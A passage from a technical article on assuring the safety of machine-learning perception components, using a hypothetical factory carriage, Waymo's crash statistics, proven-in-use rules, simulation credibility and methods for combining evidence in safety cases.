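But if no two channels miss the same person in that smaller test, the result supports only a joint failure rate below 1 in 1,000, which is no better than the claim for a single channel. The testers would again need a million people to show by testing alone that joint failures are rarer than 3 in a million.

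The same applies to a monitor. To support the claim that it misses fewer than 1% of the network's failures, testers need to see it catch 299 failures without missing any. If the network fails on one person in 1,000, collecting that many failures takes about 299,000 people. Testing the network and monitor together to support a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 takes almost the same number.

Redundancy therefore reduces the testing needed only if engineers have other grounds for believing that the channels fail independently, such as sensors that work on different physical principles or separate training data for each channel. Werling and colleagues recommend both. Testers can also collect failures faster by looking for them, for instance by staging crossings at dusk with pedestrians in dark clothing, but a monitor that catches staged failures may do worse on natural ones.

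Looking for shared causes takes well-designed experiments. Werling and colleagues illustrate this with generated data, where the right answer is known. In their example, the angle of another vehicle affects a sensor's detection distance only when the car is driving fast. Varying one condition at a time, with speed kept low while the angle changed, showed no clear effect in 100 runs, but testing all 16 combinations of four conditions revealed it in 96 runs. They advise keeping even a weak influence in the model if it affects several channels, because it can matter more to the combined risk than a strong influence on one channel.

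These measures do not necessarily reduce what the standards require. ISO 26262, for example, lowers the integrity level of redundant channels only if each one meets the safety requirement by itself, and Werling and colleagues' sensor channels cannot do this.

### Assuming that the component fails

British nuclear regulators have considered a rule that avoids most of these calculations. In 2023, ONR and the Environment Agency ran a "sandbox" in which regulators and companies worked through two hypothetical uses of AI, one in inspecting structures and the other in a robot arm that handles radioactive material inside a sealed glovebox. The participants did not think anyone could yet put a reliability figure on an AI component, and they feared that such figures could encourage the wrong behaviour.

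ONR/Environment Agency's *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector* advises users to set an AI component's probability of failure to 1 wherever the consequences could be significant, until engineers have methods to assess the uncertainty. The report presents its findings as lessons from two cases, not as formal regulatory positions.

Under this rule, a monitor that misses 1% gives a combined failure rate of 1 in 100, not 1 in 100,000. The scanner and brakes would have to meet the carriage's SIL 2 limit of one miss in 114,000 people without relying on the network. But the factory would no longer have to show that the network and the scanner fail independently. The scanner's miss rate would have to hold for everyone who steps onto the rail, including everyone the network would miss.

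For the glovebox, the participants mainly proposed a container strong enough to withstand any force a faulty arm could exert. They also considered a weaker arm and a conventional system that checks each movement. If the AI fails, the equipment should put itself into a safe state and give the operator enough time to decide what to do. In its 2026 work for ONR, Adelard similarly recommends analysing the whole system before the AI component.

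The rule is easy to audit, and it prevents a developer from relying on a number that nobody can support. But it gives a network that misses 1 person in 10,000 the same credit as one that misses half of them, so the developer has no safety argument for paying for the better one. The developer has to justify using the network by some other benefit, such as keeping workers away from radiation. Engineers must also decide what "fails" means for each component, because a failed detector gives no warning, while a failed robot arm may push as hard as it can in the worst possible direction.

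### Tasks with no simpler check

The laser scanner can monitor the carriage's network because distance is a good substitute for the information the factory needs. Many perception tasks have no such substitute. A system that reads "No Entry" signs beside a taxiway cannot check its answers with radar, which may detect the board but not the words. A map could list known signs, but not those added since its last update.

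The remaining option is often a second vision network, and dusk, glare and dirty lenses affect both networks. Different training data and a different design may help, but the second network could still miss half of the first one's failures. Developers who use a second network as a monitor need direct evidence of how it performs on the first one's mistakes.

### Hazardous fallbacks

The protection a monitor gives depends on its fallback. The carriage can stop, but an aircraft that has just touched down cannot stop at once and needs steering until it does. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) studies this case for the FAA, using a hypothetical system that keeps the aircraft on the centre line. Each of the system's three cameras feeds its own neural network through a filter that rejects unfamiliar pictures.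 When a filter rejects a picture, its network gives no output.

That is a safe response for one channel, because the other two can keep working. But the hazard assessment rates the loss of all three during landing as catastrophic, the same rating it gives to seriously misleading data from them. If each filter wrongly rejected 1% of pictures independently, all three would do so together once in a million pictures, but darkness or heavy rain affects every camera at the same time.

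One network of this kind, trained only on afternoon pictures, had an average squared error of 3.3 in the afternoon and 69 at night. Training on all conditions reduced the night error to 16, still more than four times the highest daytime error. A strict filter might therefore leave the aircraft without guidance at night, while a lenient one might let it follow bad guidance. The design needs another fallback that does not depend on the cameras, or a rule against using the system in the dark.

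### False alarms

*Safe Perception* (2022), a paper on monitors for automated driving, explains that a monitor which rarely misses an object will usually raise more false alarms, which can cause frequent unwanted braking. Even a very low rate of false alarms per picture can cause many stops. Suppose the carriage's monitor checks ten pictures a second around the clock and wrongly triggers on 1 in 100,000. It then stops the carriage nearly nine times a day, or about 3,150 times a year. If 1,000 people a year step onto the rail and the network misses one of them, the monitor makes one useful stop for about 3,150 false ones. Staff may well start to ignore the monitor or switch it off, but the calculation of its benefit assumes that it is on.

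Engineers can require two alarms in a row before the carriage brakes. This would almost eliminate false alarms if they were independent from one picture to the next, but a reflection that causes one is usually still there a tenth of a second later. Waiting for the second picture also takes 100 of the 200 milliseconds the carriage has to react.

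## Operating experience and simulation

After a carriage has worked in a factory for a year, its owner knows how often it stopped for no reason and may know whether it ever failed to stop for a person. This evidence reflects the clothing, light and behaviour the carriage actually encountered, and it can reveal conditions that nobody had listed. Several standards let a developer offer such a record in place of some development evidence, but learned components have trouble meeting the requirements for this, partly because developers keep retraining them.

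### Proven in use

IEC 61508 calls this argument "proven in use", or Route 2S. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* describes it as the route for a product that was not developed to the standard but has a long operating record. An annex to the standard suggests how long that record should be. The figures below, reproduced in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, are for 95% confidence and assume no failures.

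| Level | Hours, constant demand | Demands, occasional demand |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 3 million | 300 |
| SIL 2 | 30 million | 3,000 |
| SIL 3 | 300 million | 30,000 |
| SIL 4 | 3 billion | 300,000 |

Each figure is the zero-failure bound for the strictest rate in the SIL's band. For SIL 2, that rate is one dangerous failure in ten million hours, ten times stricter than the limit used so far for the carriage. According to Analog Devices, the stricter rate may be used because a single component should account for only a tenth of the failure rate allowed for the whole safety function. One carriage would need about 3,400 years to reach 30 million hours, and a thousand carriages would need about 3.4 years. ISO 26262 has a similar provision but requires only 70% confidence, which reduces the 30 million hours to 12 million for the same failure rate.

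Operating hours are a poor measure for a person detector, because it can miss a person only when someone steps onto the rail. If 1,000 people a year do so, 30 million hours contain about 3.4 million crossings. Running the same carriages for as many hours in a warehouse without staff would provide no evidence of how well the detector recognises people.

A long record is also not enough by itself. A 2016 IEC technical specification allows the claim only for functions at SIL 1 or SIL 2, and only if the software's description meets the standard's rules for a requirements specification. The semantic gap prevents such a description for "detect any person", so the claim cannot be made for that function.

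Developers can put their operating hours into the formula only if the software's runs behave like independent trials, the log contains every failure, and future inputs have the same distribution as past ones (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015, *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*).

A frozen network that judges each picture separately carries nothing over from one picture to the next, so it cannot fail because of a value built up over earlier runs. This gives it an advantage here over many conventional programs. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* gives the example of a program that adds one to a 16-bit counter each time it runs. The program works 65,535 times and fails the next time, when the counter returns to zero.

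Keeping a complete log is harder. If the carriage fails to detect a worker who then jumps aside, the worker may not report it. If the network misses someone and a laser scanner triggers the brakes instead, the log may show a normal stop. If a log records only one missed detection in ten, a clean record supports an upper bound on the failure rate ten times as high as a complete log would. Analog Devices adds that some of the units counted may have been in storage as spares.

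Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distribution of inputs be "identical", not just "similar", because a single new input can be enough to cause failures. They describe a program that, according to its developer, did not depend on GPS signals in any way. Soon after assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program stopped working as intended. A network can have hidden dependences too. For example, its score might drop whenever yellow floor tape is in view, and a flawless record in factories without the tape would not reveal this.

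Aviation has a similar argument called product service history. According to a report for the FAA, applicants can use it to satisfy one or more objectives of DO-178C if it gives an equivalent level of confidence. But applicants have found it extremely difficult to measure past performance and show that the data are relevant to a new aircraft. The first Ariane 5 rocket, often cited as a warning, was lost in 1996 because it reused guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4, which flew a different path.

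### Why retraining resets the count

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, any change to the software restarts the count of operating hours unless the developer can justify keeping the old hours. For conventional code, the justification may be an analysis of which functions the change can affect. Retraining can alter every weight, so that analysis cannot rule out an effect on any function.

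Suppose a thousand carriages receive a retrained network every three months. Each version collects about 2.2 million hours before the next one replaces it, which is less than SIL 1 requires. The fleet could run for twenty years without a failure, and no version would qualify. Adelard points out that further training on operating data may make failures on unfamiliar inputs less likely. The new version may well be better, but the old version's hours can't be used to show that it is.

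Developers can recover part of the evidence if they store the images. They run the new version on the images from every crossing the old version handled, then examine each case where the two versions' outputs differ. This works for a detector, because the images up to the moment of braking hardly depend on the network. It works badly for a network that steers, because a different turn would have led to different images.

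### The RAND estimate and Waymo's miles

Driverless taxis have a large public record of using learned components to do a dangerous job. This record covers whole vehicles, including their sensors, conventional code and remote assistance, so it is evidence about equivalent risk but much weaker evidence about any single network.

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation estimated in *Driving to Safety* how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. The American rate at the time was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence, a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

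By the end of June 2026, Waymo had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It drives millions of miles a week, so it will have passed the RAND distance soon afterwards. However, that distance assumes no deaths, and one death raises it to 435 million miles. *Data*, a newspaper article about Waymo's record in Phoenix, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after being hit by another car. This death counts if crashes are included regardless of fault, as they are in Waymo's own comparisons.

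The answer also depends on the fatal-crash rate for human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles in Waymo's areas, excluding freeways. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles, about twice RAND's figure, partly because a crash between two cars counts twice. At this rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. A fleet no better than human drivers would have a less than 2% chance of being in at most one, and about a 6% chance of being in at most two. With a second fatal crash, the result would therefore no longer be statistically significant.

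Waymo considers its mileage too small to compare deaths separately. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety researcher, agrees that nobody has enough data yet and says in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that it will take a billion miles.

### Comparing injuries

The comparison for injuries is much firmer because injuries are more common than deaths. Waymo's researchers published peer-reviewed comparisons after 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles, and the company applies the same methods to its current data. The researchers take Waymo's crashes from reports that American law requires. For the human benchmark, they use police records and mileage estimates for ordinary roads in the same areas, and give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. They also raise the human injury figures to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report to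 the police.

The table shows the results for the 271.3 million miles. The counts in the first three rows follow from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes.

| Crashes with | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| An injury, in a crash involving a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
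| An injury, where one vehicle ran into the back of another | 88 | 169 | 48% |

Three serious crashes is a small count, but the usual 95% interval for it extends only to about nine, which would still be roughly 85% fewer than the benchmark. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the 82% reduction for all injuries would be about 74%. Neither adjustment changes the conclusion that these vehicles have been in far fewer injury crashes than average human drivers in the same places.

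Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, reached a similar result by a different method. They read the reports on 977 incidents involving several companies' vehicles and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, though the Austin figure comes from two crashes.

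The choice of benchmark makes a large difference in San Francisco. Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo concentrates on the busy streets where its cars spend most of their time and adds unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues use police reports from the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's current rate there, 0.67, is 90% below its own benchmark and 47% below that of Teoh and colleagues.

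Other criticisms concern what the comparison means:

- About half of Waymo's cars in the IIHS sample were empty when they crashed, so there were fewer people to injure. The airbag figures are a useful check, because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.
- The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues warn that a lower crash rate than theirs does not make a vehicle "safe". In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president calls the cars safer "on a limited scale".
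- Average drivers may be the wrong comparison for a taxi. Miller (2026) quotes a claim by Impact NYC that Waymo has more serious crashes than New York's for-hire fleet, though fewer injury crashes overall, and calls the claim wrong. Waymo says there are no public data on taxi or ride-hailing drivers good enough for a comparison across many kinds of crash.
- Newer cars are safer whoever drives them. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which found 90% fewer injury claims than for human-driven cars from 2018 to 2021.

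For a safety standard, the bigger difficulty is that Waymo pools the miles driven by all its software versions. Under the rules for proven in use, few of the 271.3 million miles would count as evidence for the next release. Pooling can also hide a bad version. If one release were as dangerous as an average human driver and covered 5 million miles, it would probably add only about one serious crash to the total. The record is better evidence that Waymo's way of developing and releasing software has worked so far than that any one version is safe. Aviation has a similar record for DO-178B and its successor. By 2021, after nearly 30 years, no airliner had been destroyed in passenger service because software developed to either standard failed to implement its requirements.

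### Running silently beside the old system

In silent running, often called shadow mode, the new network receives live camera images while the old program continues to control the brakes. Engineers log both outputs and review every disagreement. This tests the network on images of the people it would encounter in use, without its mistakes hurting anyone.

This could give the carriage's developer an affordable way to collect a large number of crossings. In about four months, a thousand carriages with silent networks would collect the 342,000 crossings that the SIL 2 limit requires, provided the developer left the network unchanged for that long.

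A log of disagreements omits people whom both systems miss. Suppose the network misses 1 person in 1,000, and the old program misses half of those people because they wear grey on a grey floor. The miss rate calculated from the log would be 1 in 2,000. Engineers need a third source, such as a laser scanner or staff who watch randomly chosen recordings in which neither system reported anyone. The staff would have to watch many recordings, since most would show an empty rail.

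Silent running is also less informative for components that steer or plan. A silent network may output a left turn while the real vehicle turns right, so nobody sees what the left turn would have led to. Even with a detector, people may behave differently once it takes control. Workers who learn that the new carriage stops earlier may step out later.

### Staged release

Developers can also give the component control in a few places first and use the results to support a wider release. Waymo covered 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024, according to Teoh and colleagues. It started in San Francisco with 70,000 miles in 2022.

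How fast to expand depends partly on how many people the network could miss. Suppose the carriage's network detects 3,000 people at a trial factory without missing one, which supports a miss rate below 1 in 1,000. If the developer then installs it in 100 factories, 100,000 people will cross in the first year, and a network that misses 1 in 1,000 would miss about 100 of them. With three factories, it would miss about three. Slow expansion limits the harm from a bad network, but people still need other protection while the evidence is limited. For instance, the factories could run the carriage at half a metre per second so that it stops within about 16 centimetres.

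That protection makes the evidence harder to interpret. People can easily avoid a slow carriage, so a year without injuries shows little about whether a faster carriage would be safe. The log has to record whether the network detected each person, not only whether anyone was hurt. Adelard recommends that the nuclear industry start with systems that inform, advise or have limited control before moving to full autonomy. A good record in an advisory role needs the same caution, because it may depend on operators who corrected the system's advice.

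Each stage also has to resemble the next. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix, so success in one city is weak evidence for the other. Freeways also differ from city streets. Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle construction sites, although federal data showed no such incidents in Phoenix. In a staged release, a company should act on a weakness before it appears in the crash record, as Waymo did in Phoenix.

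### What simulation adds

In an afternoon, a simulator can produce a thousand crossings in which someone kneels in front of a moving carriage at dusk, and it can repeat each one with a single condition changed. Factories cannot ask real people to do this. For the three-line network, engineers could gradually raise the brightness of a worker's overalls from black. They would find that the carriage stops for the worker up to a brightness of about 0.17 and drives on above it, which would lead them directly to the faulty weight.

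Engineers can also use simulation to study accidents too rare to wait for. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers in each with its own system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. The first result is less impressive than it sounds, because a system that obeys the speed limit and is never drunk removes many of the causes. The sample also includes only situations in which people crashed, so it leaves out crashes that only a machine would cause, such as one that results from mistaking dark overalls for the floor.

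Simulated tests favour edge cases, so engineers have to weight the results by how common each case is in real use before estimating a failure rate. They also have to check repeatability, because some simulators that use game engines give slightly different results for identical runs.

### When a simulation is credible

European type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles (Regulation 2022/1426) let manufacturers use simulation as evidence if they demonstrate its credibility. UN guidelines on testing automated driving contain much the same scheme. Both cover five properties of the simulation: what it can do, how accurately it reproduces measured data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what skill its users need, and whether it suits the purpose.

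The manufacturer describes the models and their limits, checks the code for errors and compares simulated results with physical tests. It has to choose which quantities to compare and how closely they must match. It also estimates how uncertainty in the inputs affects the results. For the carriage, the quantities might be stopping distance and the network's score for the same person in the same pose. A simulator could match stopping distance to within a centimetre and still render dark fabric too brightly, so accuracy in one quantity does not guarantee accuracy in the other.

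A few researchers have directly compared simulation with physical tests. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) simulated a self-driving car meeting a pedestrian, then repeated selected tests on a track with a real car and a dummy. The track result matched the simulation for 62.5% of those tests that were unsafe in simulation and 93.3% of those that were safe. *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2022) compared a small physical car with its virtual copy and found that many results carried over but important differences remained.

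These results favour simulation as a way to find faults, where a false alarm costs only a track test. They are much less favourable to simulation as proof of safety. Let *d* be the probability that a random situation passes in simulation but fails in reality. Then

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + *d*

A million simulated passes can make the first term on the right tiny, but they do not reduce *d*. Fremont and colleagues deliberately chose difficult tests, so their 6.7% is not an estimate of *d* in ordinary traffic. To show by testing alone that *d* is below 1 in 1,000, engineers would need to compare simulated passes with real outcomes in 2,995 situations drawn at random from real use, and find no real failures. They can rely on fewer comparisons where physics gives them other reasons to trust the simulation, as it does for braking, but they have no comparable theory of how a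 network responds to small errors in a simulated image.

### Standard objectives and the problem of starting

The two kinds of evidence can support different objectives in a safety standard:

| Objective | Operating experience | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Meet the target failure rate | Yes, if the version, conditions and log qualify | Only as far as *d* allows |
| Handle abnormal inputs and rare hazards | Seldom provides enough cases | Well suited |
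| Have complete requirements | Can reveal situations that nobody listed | Limited to what someone modelled |
| Work on the final computer and sensors | Yes | Only with the real equipment connected |
| Still work after a change | Partly, by replaying stored inputs | Yes, by repeating the tests |

Neither can stand in for code review or traceability, because neither explains why the network gives its answers.

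A developer also needs a long operating record to justify putting the system in control, but can only collect that record by putting it in control. Silent running largely avoids this problem for a detector, but a driving system has no equally good substitute. At the rate Teoh and colleagues report for human drivers in Phoenix, the 74,000 miles Waymo drove there in 2020 would include about 0.1 injury crashes, so a record with no injury crashes over that distance is almost no evidence of safety. Waymo says it decides whether to release a new version based on its safety case, not its crash record, which it uses as a check afterwards.

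Some people would accept weaker evidence at the start because delaying deployment can also lead to deaths. Waymo cites a RAND study which found, in a model, that releasing self-driving cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting for much safer ones. This result depends on the cars already being slightly safer, which a developer without an operating record has yet to show.

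## Combining evidence, and what to do when it conflicts

Before the factory puts its carriage into service, it may have a test score, a proof about a small braking network, records of the training pictures, a laser scanner as a monitor and a few months of silent running. None of these is enough by itself, and they aren't measured in the same unit. Engineers combine them in an assurance case, where they also have to explain what happens when two pieces of evidence conflict.

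### From evidence to claims

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) uses a notation in which a safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. "The carriage stops before it reaches a person" is a claim, but it is too broad to test directly. Engineers divide it into narrower claims until evidence can support or refute each one. The argument explains why the narrower claims justify the broader one, and a side claim states what must be true for that reasoning to hold.

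For the carriage, the narrower claims might be that the network detects people under the listed conditions, that the scanner triggers the brakes if the network doesn't, and that the brakes work in time. The side claim is that these three cover every way the carriage could hit someone. If a load sticks out half a metre in front, the side claim is false even if all three narrower claims are true.

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) splits the step from evidence to claim in two. Engineers first state what they measured, then what it means for safety. In one example, the measured claim is that the tests reached a specified level of structural coverage, and the useful claim is that the program contains no unreachable code. The split is valuable for a learned component because the measured claim can be true even when the useful claim doesn't follow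 from it.

To judge how well evidence *E* separates a true claim *C* from a false one, they suggest measures such as

log [P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E* | not *C*)]

Full coverage is equally probable for a good network and a bad one, because a single test can fully cover a network's code. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and its logarithm is zero. Detecting 2,995 people in a row without a miss is much stronger evidence. A network that misses 1 person in 10,000 has a 74% chance of doing this, and one that misses 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance, so the likelihood ratio is about 15.

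### Adjusting a test score for doubts about the data

Simon Burton and Benjamin Herd, who study safety assurance for machine learning, worked through an example of how doubts about data affect a test score. A component must give the right answer at least 98% of the time. It passes 39,800 of 40,000 tests, or 99.5%, which appears to be well above the requirement. But a check of 1,000 labels finds 3 wrong, and the test set's representativeness is put at 99.5%.

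Their method is subjective logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*, adding up to 1. With *r* observations in favour and *s* against,

*b* = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2)

*d* = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2)

*u* = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

With no observations, the opinion is pure uncertainty, which shrinks as observations accumulate. The example starts from three opinions:

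| Opinion about | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | 0.99495 | 0.00500 | 0.00005 |
| Labels | 0.99501 | 0.00299 | 0.00200 |
| Representativeness | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 |

The last row doesn't come from a count, so somebody has to choose how to enter it. A belief of 0.99 and an uncertainty of 0.01 correspond to 99.5%, because by default the method counts half the uncertainty as favourable.

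The next step, which Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, call trust discounting, uses one opinion to decide how far to trust another. Engineers multiply the belief and disbelief from the tests by their belief in the labels, then by their belief in representativeness. Whatever this removes becomes uncertainty:

*b* = 0.99 × 0.99501 × 0.99495 ≈ 0.9801

*d* = 0.99 × 0.99501 × 0.00500 ≈ 0.0049

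*u* = 1 − 0.9801 − 0.0049 = 0.0150

The adjusted estimate is *b* + *u*/2, or 98.76%, still above the target. But each opinion also corresponds to a curve showing how plausible each success rate is. An uncertainty of 0.0150 is equivalent to having about 131 observations, so the 95% interval starts at about 96%, below the target. Without the two doubts, it would have started at 99.4%.

Running ten times as many tests with the same success rate would reduce the uncertainty only from 0.0150 to 0.0149. Engineers would have to reduce it to about 0.006 to raise the lower bound to 98%. Two-thirds of the uncertainty comes from representativeness, so a factory in this position should spend its money on finding out who crosses the rail.

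The result is sensitive to that one judgement. If someone enters the 99.5% as a belief of 0.995 and a disbelief of 0.005, the estimate becomes 99.0% and the lower bound about 97%. The treatment of labels is less worrying, because a different method gives nearly the same answer. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) cautiously assumes that every wrong label hides a failure, which raises the failure rate from the measured 0.5% to 0.8%. Subjective logic gives 0.75% if labels are the only doubt.

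Herd and Burton also tried the method on a real network for German traffic signs. It recognised 470 of 480 construction signs, or 98%. Allowing for the small sample gave a cautious estimate of 95.6%, and allowing for errors in the network's confidence scores lowered it to 94%. They acknowledge that experiments are still needed to show how well such figures capture the real statistical uncertainty.

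Discounting treats a doubtful assumption as a reason to know less. Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, also ask what the system does when the assumption is false. In ordinary probabilities, with *A* for the assumption, their structure is

P(safe) = P(*A*) × P(safe | *A*) + P(not *A*) × P(safe | not *A*)

Suppose the carriage's lens is clean for 99% of crossings, and the carriage then stops for 99.9% of people. When the lens is dirty, a separate check detects the dirt and stops the carriage 90% of the time. Overall, the carriage stops for 0.99 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.9, or 99.8%, of people. Without the check, and if the network detects no one through a dirty lens, the figure is 98.9%. Even perfect detection through a clean lens would raise that only to 99%, so evidence about the lens check is more useful here than a better test score.

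### Why two lines of argument are not twice as good

British nuclear assessors ask for two legs of justification, and a former British defence standard suggested logical proof as one leg and statistical testing as the other. The reasoning is similar to that for redundant hardware, since a mistake in one leg need not affect the other.

Suppose each of two lines of evidence, taken alone, leaves an assessor with 10% doubt. Multiplying the two figures to get 1% is wrong even if the lines are completely independent, because both figures include whatever the assessor believed at the start. If the assessor was already 80% sure, the starting odds were 4 to 1. A line that raises this to 90%, or 9 to 1, multiplies the odds by 2.25. Two such lines give 4 × 2.25 × 2.25, or about 20 to 1, which leaves 4.7% doubt.

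Lines of argument are seldom independent, though. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled a system that must fail less than once in 1,000 demands. One line of argument rests on testing the system, and the other on a proof that it meets its specification. Testers need an oracle, a way to decide whether each answer is right. An error in the specification undermines the proof and also makes an error in the oracle more likely. In one reasonably plausible case, testing and proof together left a third as much doubt as testing alone.

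They also found that a second line can lower confidence even when its result is entirely favourable. Some invented numbers show one way this could happen. Take 1,000 components, of which 800 are safe. One in ten has a vague specification, whether or not it is safe:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Good specification | 720 | 180 |
| Vague specification | 80 | 20 |
| Pass the tests | 800 | 20 |
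| Pass the tests and the proof | 216 | 18 |

Testers catch all 180 unsafe components that have a good specification, but none of the 20 that have a vague one. Of the components that pass the tests, 2.4% are unsafe. Good specifications are demanding, so engineers manage a proof for only a fifth of the components that have one. Vague specifications are easy to satisfy, and engineers manage a proof for nine-tenths of those components. A proof therefore makes it more likely that the specification was vague, and 7.7% of the components that both pass the tests and have a proof are unsafe.

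Littlewood and Wright leave open whether this happens when real experts judge real systems. For a person detector, the shared weakness is more likely to be the list of conditions, which may leave kneeling workers out of the test pictures, the data records and the simulator. The laser scanner makes a better second line because it doesn't depend on pictures of kneeling workers.

A second line can also limit the damage if the first is wrong. Strigini (2025) calls this a backup claim. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that the network and scanner together miss at most 1 person in 100,000. If that is wrong, nothing yet excludes a carriage that misses everybody, so the cautious figure for the next person is about 5%. Now add the claim that the scanner alone misses at most 1 in 1,000. If the assessor is certain of it, the figure becomes

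0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00006

or about 1 in 17,000. The backup claim is a hundred times weaker than the main one, yet it does most of the work. It has to be very secure to do so. With a 1% chance that both claims are false, the cautious figure returns to about 1 in 100.

### Testing, defence in depth and defeaters

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised June 2025), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that an assurance case should rely mainly on what lies outside the learned component. Testing alone cannot justify the confidence that dangerous systems need. Engineers of conventional systems get the remaining confidence from understanding in near-complete detail how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for machine learning at present.

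They therefore recommend defence in depth, in which simpler systems guard the learned component and still simpler ones guard those, down to parts that engineers can verify conventionally. They call this the dependability perspective. Under the alternative, the trustworthiness perspective, developers seek confidence in the learned component itself through careful training, internal safeguards and examination. A case can lie anywhere between the two, depending on how much it relies on the component's own performance.

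The carriage's scanner suits the first approach well, but a system that reads "No Entry" signs has no such simple guard. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that many systems have this problem with perception and need both approaches. Their preference for guards is persuasive where a simple guard exists, but elsewhere the case still depends on the statistical evidence whose limits led them to that preference.

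Whichever approach the developer takes, someone should search the argument for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or a step in the reasoning. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a recording in which the network misses a worker in dark grey. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. For example, if the labellers overlooked the same workers as the network, the network may still be good enough, but its test score no longer shows that it is. Reviewers can also write a counter-case, which is an argument meant to refute the claim.

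Waymo bases its release decisions on a safety case that uses counter-arguments. For example, if the claim is that a new version is at least as safe as the last, a reviewer could object that a crash record pooled across versions would hide one bad release.

In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, engineers must refute every defeater or show that the doubt it leaves carries negligible risk. No credible new information should then change the conclusion. This standard is hard to meet for a person detector, because a reviewer can usually think of another posture that nobody has photographed. The developer can answer such objections one at a time with more pictures, or many at once with a scanner that detects people in all of those postures.

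Bloomfield and Rushby put numbers on the remaining doubt only after this scrutiny. They used to multiply the confidence in each supporting claim or, more cautiously, add up the doubts. With twenty claims at 1% doubt each, multiplying gives a total confidence of 82% and adding the doubts gives 80%. They no longer recommend either rule for general use, because the result keeps falling as claims are added, even if the extra claims support the same conclusion in different ways. Their new method uses different formulas depending on why a claim has several supports. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, a 2025 study of an argument about the misuse of large AI models for cyberattacks, found the same difficulty. It concluded that high confidence would be very hard to reach when every claim must hold, and suggested that diverse sub-arguments might help.

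### The BIG argument

A case about the carriage's network is only part of a case about the carriage. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, propose a structure for joining the parts. The name stands for balanced, integrated and grounded, and the structure has four components:

- The ethics argument weighs safety against other values. The carriage's camera films people at work, so the factory must justify the loss of privacy. It must also justify a design that leaves some groups of workers in more danger than others.
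- The system argument covers hazards, monitors, redundancy and human oversight. The scanner and the brakes belong here.
- The argument for a purpose-specific model covers a component trained for one task, and uses the AMLAS method described earlier.
- The argument for a general-purpose model covers a model that its developers trained without a particular system in mind. The carriage wouldn't need this one.

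Information has to pass between the arguments in both directions. The system argument sets the miss rate that the model's developers must achieve and the conditions under which they must achieve it. If tests show that they can't achieve it for people in dark grey, the system's designers must lower the speed, add a sensor or change the uniforms. In a medical example from Habli and colleagues, a model recommends treatment for sepsis. Doctors identify the danger of giving a drug that raises blood pressure to a patient whose pressure is already high, and developers then penalise that recommendation during training.

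This structure makes it harder to present a good model score as proof of a safe system. It doesn't determine how much each piece of evidence should count, so an assessor still needs the kinds of reasoning described above.

### When the evidence conflicts

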